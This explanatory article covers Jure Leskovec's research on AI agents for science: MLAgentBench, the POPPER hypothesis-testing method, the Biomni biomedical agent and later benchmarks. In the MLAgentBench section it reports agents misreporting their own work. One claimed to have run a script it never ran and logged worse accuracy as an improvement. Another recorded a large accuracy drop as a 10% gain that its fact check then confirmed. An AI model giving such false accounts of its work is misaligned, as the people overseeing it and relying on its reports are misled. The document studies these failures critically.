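# Jure Leskovec on AI agents as autonomous scientists

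## Leskovec, research agents and the record of what he has said

Jure Leskovec is a computer scientist at Stanford University who mainly studies machine learning on networks, data in which the links between things matter as much as the things themselves. Since 2023 he has co-written several studies of whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do scientific research. He is also a co-founder of a company that sells such a system, and since late 2025 he has spoken publicly about them, mostly to argue that they will speed up biomedical discovery.

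Leskovec earned his first degree at the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia and his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. After postdoctoral work at Cornell, he joined Stanford in September 2009, according to Stanford Data Science's *Jure Leskovec*, an older profile that also lists him as an investigator at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. On his own university page, also titled *Jure Leskovec*, he describes an interest in networks of every size, from interacting proteins in a cell to interacting people in a society, and singles out drug discovery among the applications. So he came to research agents as a computer scientist with a long-standing interest in biology, rather than as a bench scientist.

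Leskovec co-founded Kosei, a machine learning startup that Pinterest later bought, and served as Pinterest's chief scientist, according to a conference biography, IW3C2's *Jure Leskovec*. In 2022 he co-founded Kumo AI, whose models make business predictions, such as which customers are about to leave. Goldman (2026), in *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition*, reported in June that Nvidia had acquired Kumo and that Kumo's three founders had moved to Nvidia the month before. She relied on two unnamed sources, and Nvidia declined to comment, but the founders' LinkedIn profiles already listed them as Nvidia employees. In July, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, still identified him as the inaugural Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor in the School of Engineering.

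### Agents, co-scientists and AI scientists

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses an action, such as running code, receives the result, and chooses again. Suppose a biologist gives an agent a spreadsheet of patients and asks whether those who took a certain drug slept longer. The agent writes and runs a short program to compare the two groups, but the program fails because the spreadsheet has no column called "sleep". The agent lists the column names, finds "sleep_minutes", corrects the program, runs it again and reports the difference. A chatbot that cannot run code could at best explain how to make the comparison. *Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), makes the same distinction using groceries, where a chatbot writes the shopping list and an agent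 with the right permissions also places the order.

Code for data analysis rarely works the first time, so agents are useful for it mostly because they can recover from errors. But a program that runs without errors can still compare the wrong patients, and the agent may not catch the mistake. Biomni, the biomedical agent that Leskovec's group built, can produce plausible but wrong outputs. Its developers stress that a scientist has to verify its work, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

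Systems can also be sorted by how much of the research the agent does, and one way to do this is to ask who makes each of three choices.

| | Who chooses the question? | Who chooses the method? | Who decides on the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The human | The human | The human |
| AI co-scientist | The human | The agent, though the human can step in | The human, judging what the agent reports |
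| AI scientist | Largely the agent | The agent | Largely the agent |

A statistics package is a tool. An AI co-scientist does research tasks alongside a human, and an AI scientist is meant to carry out several stages of research, from hypothesis to analysis, largely by itself. Biomni is an AI co-scientist in its ordinary use, as Stanford HAI describes it. A human scientist types a request, and the agent finds suitable software and draws up a plan. The scientist can review the plan, watch each step and intervene.

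Writers in the field do not keep to these boundaries. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI scientists" for collaborative agents that keep humans in the process of discovery, which are co-scientists by the table's definitions. Marinka Zitnik, who co-wrote that paper, still uses the term this way. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), AI scientists generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyze data, but human scientists choose which experiments to pursue in the closed loop she envisages.

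The term "co-scientist" is also used for agents described as autonomous. Stanford Report's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (2026) applies it to agents that "can act independently", and AACR describes co-scientists as "autonomous companions". The 2026 *Science* paper on Biomni is titled *Autonomous biomedical research with an artificial intelligence agent*, although Leskovec himself calls the system a co-scientist. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) writes that Leskovec's company is building "the AI Scientist", but describes the human scientist as the conductor. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears if "autonomous" means only that the agent works through a task unaided, since a human may still have chosen the task.

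Sometimes, though, it is unclear whether the user or the agent chose the question. In July 2026, Stanford published two accounts of what appears to be the same case, in which a user gave Biomni more than 450 files of data from people wearing glucose monitors. According to Stanford Report's *Meet Biomni* (2026), the user asked for "interesting and plausible hypotheses", which left the agent to find its own question. According to Stanford HAI, the user asked about "biologically meaningful thermogenic patterns", or patterns in how the body produces heat, so the user had already picked the topic. The user may have typed both at different points. The first wording puts the case near the bottom row of the table and the second puts it in the middle, so a reader would need the full exchange to know how independently Biomni worked.

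### Papers, interviews and podcast descriptions

There are several kinds of evidence about what Leskovec thinks, and some are stronger than others. The oldest kind is papers he co-authored. The main ones are MLAgentBench (2023), which tested agents on machine learning experiments; POPPER (2025), a method for testing hypotheses; and Biomni, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* on 9 July 2026.

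Papers like these are good evidence of what a group did and found, but weaker evidence of what any one member believes. *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has twenty-three authors, with Leskovec listed last, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. He presumably agreed with the text, but it is not known whether he wrote any given sentence or would have put the point more strongly or more cautiously.

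English-language searches turn up no talk or interview from 2023 to mid-2025 in which Leskovec discusses research agents, so his views in those years are known only through joint papers. The Slovenian press might hold something. western-bioinfo's *Kexin Huang* is a talk from roughly that time about building a biomedical agent, but the speaker is Leskovec's doctoral student, then in the fourth year of his PhD. Leskovec spoke about research agents more in later years, but this doesn't show that he changed his mind, since there is no earlier statement to compare with the later ones.

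The public conversations begin on December 10, 2025, when the biotechnology company Genentech released *Foundation Models and Agents* (2025), an episode of its podcast Two Scientists Walk Into Bar, with Leskovec and Aviv Regev, who heads Genentech's research and early development organization. The episode's description lists autonomous agents, laboratory automation and the changing role of scientists as topics. The producers wrote that description, so the source for what Leskovec said is the transcript that Genentech publishes. Regev is also a co-author of the Biomni preprint, so this was a conversation between collaborators.

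The same caution applies to Leskovec's CNBC appearance from about that time. Making Data Simple's *Fresh off a high-profile appearance on CNBC!* (2025), a note introducing the replay of an older podcast interview, describes him as having discussed how autonomous agents will reshape jobs and productivity, but that wording is the podcast's.

Direct quotations from Leskovec become plentiful in 2026. The first substantial set is in *Stanford’s Biomni-AD team wins $1 million prize for Alzheimer’s research tool* (2026), a 15 April report in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily about a version of Biomni for Alzheimer's research. Leskovec also presented Biomni at that year's annual meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), and an AACR article of 18 June reports the talk and quotes him. This article is probably the most useful single source because it includes his answer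 to the criticism that an agent that adapts to its user might start to flatter them. In most of the other coverage, he explains the project without being challenged.

TWIML AI's podcast *Relational Foundation Models for Enterprise Data with Jure Leskovec* (21 May 2026) is mostly not relevant here. Its description covers models of the cell and Kumo's business predictions, and Biomni appears only in the list of resources.

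Publication in *Science* led to a burst of coverage in July. Stanford HAI and Stanford Report each ran an article with its own quotations from Leskovec, which other outlets then copied. For example, every remark by Leskovec in Refractor's 10 July article, *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*, repeats one in Stanford Report. Counting articles would therefore badly overstate how often he has made a given claim.

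The last item is *How AI dreams up new science*, a 2026 episode of Night Science, a podcast on scientific creativity hosted by the scientists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher. In their episode description, the hosts describe agents as proposing hypotheses and then trying "to kill them with more data", and they wonder whether taste, intuition or even procrastination will remain human specialties. The description is in the hosts' words, so it can't be quoted as Leskovec's view.

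### Two Huangs and two virtual colleagues

Two researchers named Huang have led work on agents with Leskovec, so "Huang and Leskovec" could refer to either one's work with him. Qian Huang led MLAgentBench. Kexin Huang led POPPER and Biomni, and now runs the company that grew out of Biomni.

People also tend to attribute Kexin Huang's remarks to Leskovec, his former supervisor, because both men's remarks appear in the same articles. Stanford Report attributes to both men the view that Biomni will not replace human scientists, and adds that choosing to pursue a scientific direction demands human experience and reasoning. The next words, "And it always will", are Huang's alone, as is the widely repeated line that this is "not about machines taking over science". Leskovec's quoted remarks in that article do not include a claim about what no machine will ever do, which is much harder to defend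 than a claim about what Biomni cannot do today.

The word "virtual" is the other likely source of confusion. The Virtual Lab is a project of James Zou, also at Stanford, and Leskovec does not lead it. Zou's abstract for a seminar at NC State describes a team of AI scientist agents that hold research meetings with one another to work on open-ended projects. Leskovec's team uses the phrase "virtual AI biologist" for Biomni, a single agent that works alongside human biologists.

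### Phylo, and what Leskovec stands to gain

Biomni began at Stanford in June 2024 as an open-source project, according to the launch announcement from Phylo (2026), the company that now develops it. The team spun Biomni out of the university in September 2025. Kexin Huang leads Phylo, and both Stanford HAI and the investor Menlo Ventures list Leskovec as scientific co-founder. Menlo gives the same title to the Stanford geneticist Le Cong, another author of the preprint. In February 2026 Phylo announced a $13.5 million seed round led jointly by Andreessen Horowitz and a fund that Menlo runs with the AI company Anthropic.

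Phylo's product, Biomni Lab, is a workspace where biologists direct AI agents. The original public platform has moved to Phylo, but the underlying code remains open source. Phylo also offers universities an academic program.

Leskovec made all of the statements quoted above after the spin-out, when he had a commercial interest in the field. MLAgentBench, POPPER and the Biomni preprint came before it, although a team may be thinking about a company well before founding one. His reported move to Nvidia adds a less direct interest, since Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run.

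Readers of the coverage could easily miss Leskovec's connection to Phylo. Stanford HAI states his role there. AACR mentions the commercial spin-out and its venture funding, but not his position in the company. The Stanford Report article, which Refractor drew on, says that Huang heads a startup to bring the technology to market but omits that Leskovec co-founded it. The Stanford Daily does not mention the company.

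Several of the publishers have ties to Leskovec's work. Stanford HAI funded part of Biomni through a grant. Genentech, which produced the December podcast, also helped fund Biomni and contributed researchers.

None of this shows that Leskovec is wrong. He may well have co-founded Phylo because he already believed what he now says in interviews, and people who build a system usually know it best. But it does affect which of his claims readers can accept on his word alone. When he estimates how many hours Biomni saves a scientist, he is also estimating the value of something his company sells, so readers should want a measurement from someone else. Claims based on the open-source code are easier to check, because a laboratory with no stake in Phylo can run the agent on its own data.

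## 2023 to 2024: how agents performed on machine learning experiments

Leskovec's earliest paper on research agents tested them in his own field, machine learning. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023), Qian Huang, Jian Vora, Percy Liang and Leskovec introduced MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They chose machine learning because its experiments are fairly quick, happen entirely on a computer and produce a clear number, such as the share of pictures a model labels correctly. They already had other sciences in mind, and a footnote mentions an agent that could run biology experiments.

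Huang and colleagues presented this version at a workshop in December 2023. A revised version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following July.

### What the agent gets and what it can do

Each task consists of a written description and a folder of files. The description gives the goal, the measure of success and the required format of the answer. For example, the agent might have to improve the accuracy of the model in train.py and save its predictions in submission.csv. The folder holds the data, without the answers for the test portion, and usually starter code that trains a simple model.

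The agent can list, read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script and submit a final answer. Some of its actions call a second language model for tasks such as summarizing a long file or making an edit the agent has described in words. The authors call the result of an action, such as a program's output or an error message, an observation. In the 2023 experiments, a run ended when the agent submitted an answer or reached its action limit. The limit was 50 for agents using Anthropic's Claude-1 and 30 for those using OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost more to run.

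The agent builds on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions and observations. Huang and colleagues added a form that the model had to fill in before every action. The model first wrote what the last observation meant. It then copied out its whole plan with the results so far, and marked which of its new statements the observation had confirmed and which were guesses. Copying the plan each time kept it in the prompt even when older steps no longer fit. The full agent also summarized each step in a file called the Research Log and could later retrieve relevant parts of it.

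These notes did not always help. On the easiest tasks, agents did better without the Research Log, and on one of them Claude-1 without the log beat GPT-4 with it. The paper suggests that a long history distracted the model, and reports that agents with the log were more likely to attempt big changes and get stuck debugging them. On harder tasks, the log generally seemed useful.

The success rate is the percentage of runs whose final result beats the average score of the starter code by more than 10%. This is a modest threshold because the starter models are mostly simple. For four tasks the starter code did not run by itself, so the baseline was random guessing. In one of these tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the agent only had to do clearly better than chance.

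### One run, from starter code to score

The 2023 paper includes the full log of a run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The agent used Claude-1 without the Research Log. It had to improve on the starter model by more than 10%, with at most ten passes through the training data.

The agent listed the files, read train.py and ran it unchanged to get a baseline. It then made three copies, each with one change, and ran them in turn.

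| Change to the starter code | Test accuracy | The agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.53% | Baseline |
| Raise the learning rate, the size of each training step | 9.99% | Much worse |
| Add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training | 49.34% | Improved |
| Add more filters, the parts of the network that detect visual patterns | 64.31% | Improved |

The agent chose the last model and submitted its final answer. Accuracy had risen by 11.8 percentage points, or 22% relative to the baseline, so the run passes the 10% rule by either measure.

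The log contains several mistakes. The agent recorded the dropout result as an improvement although accuracy had fallen by three points. Its edit had also created the dropout layers without connecting them to the network, so the script trained the original model again, and the three-point difference was presumably chance. The agent then wrote a new script to save its predictions and reported having run it, but never ran it. The predictions were saved anyway, because the previous script still contained the starter code's lines for saving them. Success under the 10% rule therefore shows only that the submitted file was good enough, and judging the agent's reasoning requires reading the log.

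### Old datasets and recent contests

In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues ran agents on 13 tasks using seven models: GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini-Pro, Mixtral and three generations of Claude. The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on recent challenges from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests.

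The 2023 version had 15 tasks and tested two models, of which GPT-4 did better. GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of runs on ogbn-arxiv, a dataset Leskovec had helped to create, where the task is to classify scientific papers by subject using the citations between them. Its success rate was as low as 10% on recent Kaggle challenges and 0% on BabyLM, a research challenge to train a language model on a small amount of text. No agent completed either of two further tasks, which required agents to produce working research tools and had no numerical score. Dropping those two would explain why the later version has 13 tasks.

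The range was about as wide in both years, but the figures are a poor guide to how fast agents improved because the tasks and the models both changed. The 2023 samples were also small. GPT-4 had eight attempts at each task, so "almost 90%" presumably means seven out of eight, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 98%.

One possible reason agents did so much better on the old datasets is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test answers or material that gives them away. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which includes years of tutorials and shared code for CIFAR-10. The recent Kaggle contests had opened only two to ten months before the 2023 paper, which used them partly to avoid this problem.

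If contamination explains the gap, the high scores are weak evidence that agents can do research, because research problems don't have published answers. An agent that recalls a known method could still save an engineer a lot of time, though the term "AI scientist" suggests a different job.

The recent tasks also differed from the old ones in other ways, and some were probably harder. The CIFAR-10 starter model was so small that enlarging it was enough to pass. The recent contests included finding aircraft contrails in satellite images and predicting the progression of Parkinson's disease. Unclear instructions could also mislead an agent. During the benchmark's development, an agent on the Parkinson's task raised its score from 61.40 to 76.16 and recorded this as progress. The score measured error, and the task description had not explained that lower was better.

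Familiarity and difficulty probably both affected the agents' results, but MLAgentBench has too few tasks, differing in too many ways, to separate the two effects. A cleaner test would give agents a new dataset about as hard as CIFAR-10, or compare models trained before and after the solutions to the same contest became public.

### Planning and hallucination

Both versions list long-term planning and hallucination as key challenges. To study these problems, Huang and colleagues read the CIFAR-10 run logs themselves, because they found a language model too unreliable to do the grading.

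Hallucination here means reporting something the agent has not observed or something its own results contradict. In one run, the baseline accuracy was 51.80% and the agent's new model reached 26.35%, but the agent recorded a 10% improvement that met the goal. The form had a "Fact Check" entry meant to catch such errors, but the agent used it to confirm the claim. About 20% of Claude-1's CIFAR-10 runs failed because of hallucination.

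Planning failures were less blatant. One example is an agent that discards some columns of the data before checking whether they help to predict the answer. Most bad plans came in the first few steps, and agents rarely recovered from them. Overambition was a related problem. In 40% of its runs, Claude-1 planned an edit too complex for it to debug and got stuck. GPT-4 avoided hallucination and debugging trouble on this task, so its failures came mostly from bad plans. This gave some reason to expect that better models would eliminate the clumsier errors before the errors of judgment.

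Despite the sobering 0% results, the authors write in both versions of the paper that their best agent could build "compelling" models on many of the tasks, with plans that were easy for a human to interpret. In 2023 they concluded that the agents showed promise but that there was "still a long way until they can succeed reliably". They also warned that such agents could become increasingly dangerous with direct access to personal data, the internet, bank accounts or military devices. For future work, they wanted to study how people and agents collaborate, which is closer to the co-scientist Leskovec now promotes than to a scientist working alone.

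### Later benchmarks

These tests used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date. Three later benchmarks give some idea of what has changed, although each measures something different.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) collects 75 past Kaggle competitions and measures how often an agent's score would have earned a medal. A bronze required a place in the top 40% of a small competition or the top 10% of one with a thousand teams or more. The best agent at launch, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned a bronze or better in 16.9% of the competitions. Kaggle keeps its test answers private, so the benchmark uses new test sets made from the public training data, which makes the comparison with human entrants rough.

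MLE-bench also shows how much a score can depend on the program around the model. Using GPT-4o, the MLAgentBench agent won medals in 1.6% of competitions, while another agent, AIDE, won medals in 8.6%. The low scores of 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect the simple design of the MLAgentBench agent as well as the limits of the models.

By February 2026, the best agents without a known leak had reached 61.3% on the *MLE-bench* leaderboard. One agent scored 77.8%, but its developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers. Such leaks differ from contamination because the answers are in the files the agent receives, not in the model's training data. For example, in one competition agents predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza.

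Kaggle contests mostly reward good engineering, so an agent can do well without inventing anything. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) instead used competitions on open research problems, where a good entry needs a new method. Its main score measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry an agent closes. If the baseline scored 50 and the best human 70, an agent scoring 60 would have closed half the gap. The best result was 9.3%, from a Gemini model running in MLAgentBench's own agent. Giving it ideas from humans or another AI system did not consistently help, so a lack of ideas was probably not its only problem.

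The most recent of the three benchmarks, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), tests how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also helped develop MLE-bench. The problem is fixed, and the model chooses an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. The score is the amount of computing a human expert needs divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2.

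Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 relative to the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts on each of eight tasks, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be narrow or very large. By this measure, the best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by the final quality of their results, however, it has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private to prevent contamination.

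The figures 37.5%, 9.3% and 2.3 do not form a single trend because they measure different things. An MLAgentBench agent could have a good idea and still fail because it could not debug the code, as Claude-1 did in 40% of its CIFAR-10 runs. TasteVal deliberately removes that difficulty, and its score is a ratio of computing used rather than a share of successful runs. Still, a model that chooses experiments better than the best of the recruited experts is much more capable than anything Huang and colleagues tested.

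*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can choose a problem worth working on, which TasteVal does not. The study compared research proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the human work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Good ideas that nobody published that year earn no credit, so the method may underrate original proposals.

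## 2025: a method for testing hypotheses and a general biomedical agent

MLAgentBench scores each run, but a biologist who asks whether a gene affects the immune system has no known answer to check against, so an agent could report a false finding without anyone noticing. In February 2025, Leskovec and colleagues proposed POPPER, a method for limiting such errors. In June, they released Biomni, an agent for many kinds of biomedical research.

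### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out to automate hypothesis testing because language models produce hypotheses faster than people can test them. One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal. This is too broad to test directly, so their method, POPPER, tests its implications one at a time. For instance, if ZAP70 had nothing to do with IL-2, its activity should not rise and fall with that of genes in the IL-2 pathway. If it did, that would be evidence against the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no effect on IL-2.

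Each round has three steps:

1. A design agent proposes a test. It sees the column names and a sample row of each data table, plus the results of earlier rounds, but not the rest of the data. It therefore can't pick a test because it already knows the answer will be favorable.
2. A checker, also a language model, scores the test's relevance to the main hypothesis from 0.1 to 1.0, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. In the published logs, tests that scored 0.8 went ahead and tests that scored 0.6 did not.
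3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, using ReAct, and returns a p-value. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. In practice, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, as ordinary significance tests do. If it fails, its instructions require the final answer "False", even if the model's own assessment is that the hypothesis being tested is true. "False" here means only that POPPER did not find enough evidence for that hypothesis.

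### Adding up the evidence

A researcher who keeps running tests and stops at the first good result will accept too many false hypotheses. To avoid this, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect:

e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the e-value from this formula averages exactly 1. The published examples match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. A p-value below 0.25 then gives an e-value above 1 and raises the total, while a p-value above 0.25 lowers it.

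POPPER multiplies the e-values to get the total evidence, E, and accepts the hypothesis once E ≥ 1/α, where α is the highest Type-I error rate the user will tolerate. For example, α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 10. The same reasoning applies to gambling. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair or unfavorable bets can't expect to leave with more than a dollar, whenever they stop, so their chance of ever reaching ten dollars is at most one in ten.

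The ZAP70 example took four rounds.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Total, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70's activity tracks that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the IL-2 pathway's | None | 0.5, apparently | 1.33 |
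| 4 | Whether rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues give no result for the third round, but their final total is correct only if POPPER assigned that round p = 1.0, which halved the evidence. In another log, POPPER did this when the agent could not run a test. Without the halving, the total would have been about 61. Both totals exceed 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis either way.

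Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach the threshold alone, compared with 0.1 or less for an ordinary one-off test with the same α.

### Error rates and the comparison with experts

Huang and colleagues tried POPPER on three datasets. Two concern genes that may regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. The true hypotheses in these two come from a laboratory screen that switched genes on or off in human immune cells. The third, DiscoveryBench, has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. To make false hypotheses, the team shuffled the columns of the data so that any real relationship disappeared.

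In the table, each cell gives the Type-I error rate and then the power, with α = 0.1.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 0.103 / 0.638 | 0.082 / 0.580 | 0.085 / 0.591 |
| POPPER without the checker | 0.134 / 0.610 | 0.340 / 0.897 | 0.300 / 0.717 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values | 0.311 / 0.741 | 0.264 / 0.800 | 0.173 / 0.650 |
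| A plain ReAct agent | 0.078 / 0.383 | 0.000 / 0.010 | 0.000 / 0.020 |

POPPER kept its errors close to the target but missed about four in ten true hypotheses. Its error rate of 0.103 is slightly over the limit, but it counts as controlled in the paper because the difference is within one standard deviation. The plain agent made no errors on the gene datasets, mainly because it accepted almost no hypotheses. Removing the checker roughly quadrupled the error rate on IL-2, so POPPER's reliability depends heavily on a language model's judgment about relevance.

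The choice of model matters too. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same formula, the error rate on IL-2 was 0.78. The formula can't correct for a model that chooses bad tests or calculates bad p-values.

In a separate study, nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two IL-2 hypotheses, and half of the 18 were false. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine false hypotheses, a single mistake moves the error rate by 11 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real gap, so its evidence for POPPER's speed advantage is much clearer than its evidence for equal accuracy. Two of the nine participants also described themselves as beginners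 at analyzing genetic data.

The team used OpenAI's o1 to sort 128 failed runs by cause and checked 30 of the labels by hand. Misread p-values were the most common cause (35.9%), followed by ineffective tests (28.1%), tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17.2%) and faulty implementation (8.6%). In one false acceptance, the agent was supposed to examine immune traits related to IL-2. Instead, it treated a strong result about a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as evidence about IL-2.

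Hallucination, one of the main problems in MLAgentBench, accounted for only one POPPER failure. The systems and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the POPPER failures look more like careless analysis. Later models made similar mistakes. In one case from *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data but fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway and reached a false conclusion.

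### What the guarantee depends on

POPPER's guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis of each smaller test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Many of the biological tests in the published logs probably don't meet this condition.

In the log for GRAP2, another gene that may regulate IL-2, the agent based a test on the premise that if GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2, the activity of the two genes should not be correlated across tissues. But two genes can both be active wherever there are many immune cells without either affecting the other, which is an example of confounding. The checker noted that correlation does not prove causation, yet it still gave the test 0.8. Its scoring guide covers how relevant and informative a test is, which is different from whether the test's null hypothesis must hold if GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2.

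The experiments did not show how often this matters. Shuffling the columns destroys the confounded correlations along with the real ones, so the false cases were easier than those a biologist would face. The error rate of 0.082 therefore measures how often POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the data contain no pattern. A harder test would leave the data intact and use genes that the laboratory screen found to have no effect on IL-2.

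A second problem with the GRAP2 log is that all four rounds used the activity of the same two genes in the same table, and three of them tested essentially the same correlation in different ways. The four p-values (0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056) bring E to 20.9, while the first alone gives only 2.8. Multiplying e-values is valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the data already used, but a correlation that showed up in round one was very likely to show up again in round three. The guarantee therefore does not cover how POPPER reached its result, although GRAP2 is a true positive in the benchmark.

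Even a valid guarantee applies to only one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a laboratory gives POPPER 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. With a power of 0.6 and an error rate of 0.1, it would accept 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so about three-quarters of the accepted hypotheses would be false. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest, as future work, using the e-values to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) pursues this kind of control for the different problem of finding out how AI models behave.

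POPPER could in principle request new laboratory experiments, but the tested version only analyzes existing data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) praises it for using agents to scrutinize hypotheses, but considers its reliance on static databases a limitation. Researchers could settle the GRAP2 question more directly by switching off the gene and measuring IL-2.

### How Biomni works

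POPPER starts with a hypothesis and returns a verdict. Biomni accepts much broader requests, such as diagnosing a rare disease or planning an experiment. To decide what tools it would need, Huang and colleagues took the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints. A language model read the 2,500 papers in chunks and listed the tasks, software and databases that the research required. (The preprint's abstract puts the number of papers at "tens of thousands", which doesn't match the method it describes.)

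The team narrowed the results to about 1,900 recurring tasks, then removed duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code. Scientists and coding agents built tools for the specialized tasks that remained, and each tool had to pass a test case. The finished collection has 150 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The tools include laboratory protocols and specialized AI models as well as ordinary programs.

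When a user submits a request, a separate language model selects the resources that seem relevant, because describing all of them would overload the prompt. The agent then writes a numbered plan. It carries out each step by writing code in Python, R or Bash, reads the output, revises the plan if necessary and continues until it has an answer. With code, it can repeat an operation over hundreds of files or combine several tools in one step, which is awkward for an agent that can only call one tool at a time.

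### Biomni's benchmark results

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. On questions that require searching databases, Biomni scored 74.4%, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a general coding agent. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.8% for the experts. The team used an eighth of the benchmark to save money, and had adjusted Biomni's tools using a separate set of 45 questions. These are good results, but answering short questions with known answers is only a small part of an expert's job.

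Biomni did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. It correctly answered 17.3% of a 52-question biomedical subset, compared with 6.0% for the language model alone, 12.2% for an agent with access to the literature and 12.8% for the coding agent. Biomni's lead over the coding agent was two or three questions.

The preprint also introduces eight tasks that the team had not used during development:

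- finding the genetic variant most likely to cause a trait
- finding the gene responsible within a stretch of DNA linked to a trait
- choosing genes for a CRISPR gene-editing screen
- diagnosing a rare disease
- finding the gene behind a patient's illness
- matching existing drugs to new diseases
- labeling cell types
- identifying microbes associated with a disease

Biomni outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools by an average of 402.3%, the coding agent by 43.0%, and a version of itself that used ReAct instead of code-based planning by 20.4%. These averages are misleading because a few tasks dominate them. On one task, Biomni scored 21 times as high as the plain model, which accounts for about three-quarters of the 402.3%. That average also seems to exclude a task on which the plain model scored zero. The median gain over the coding agent was 19.4%, which is a more realistic estimate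 of what Biomni's design adds.

The tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that the team had not tuned Biomni on them. Several use public data, so contamination is possible, as it was in MLAgentBench. Biomni can also search the literature, and it relied heavily on this when choosing genes for the CRISPR screen. That task uses results published in 2022, from the same laboratory study that supplied POPPER's true hypotheses. Looking up published results is a legitimate research skill, but it is little evidence of how Biomni would do on a screen that nobody has run.

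### The cloning test

Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, often a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, so that cells can copy it. Huang and colleagues asked Biomni, human scientists and an ordinary language model to write complete cloning protocols and map the finished plasmids. A reviewer scored each answer for accuracy and completeness without knowing its source.

Biomni matched the experts and beat a trainee in far less time. *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts Biomni's score at around 4.5 out of 5, citing an interview with co-author Serena Zhang. The size of the test is unclear because the preprint's results section describes ten tasks with one expert and one trainee, while its methods section describes twenty tasks with three experts.

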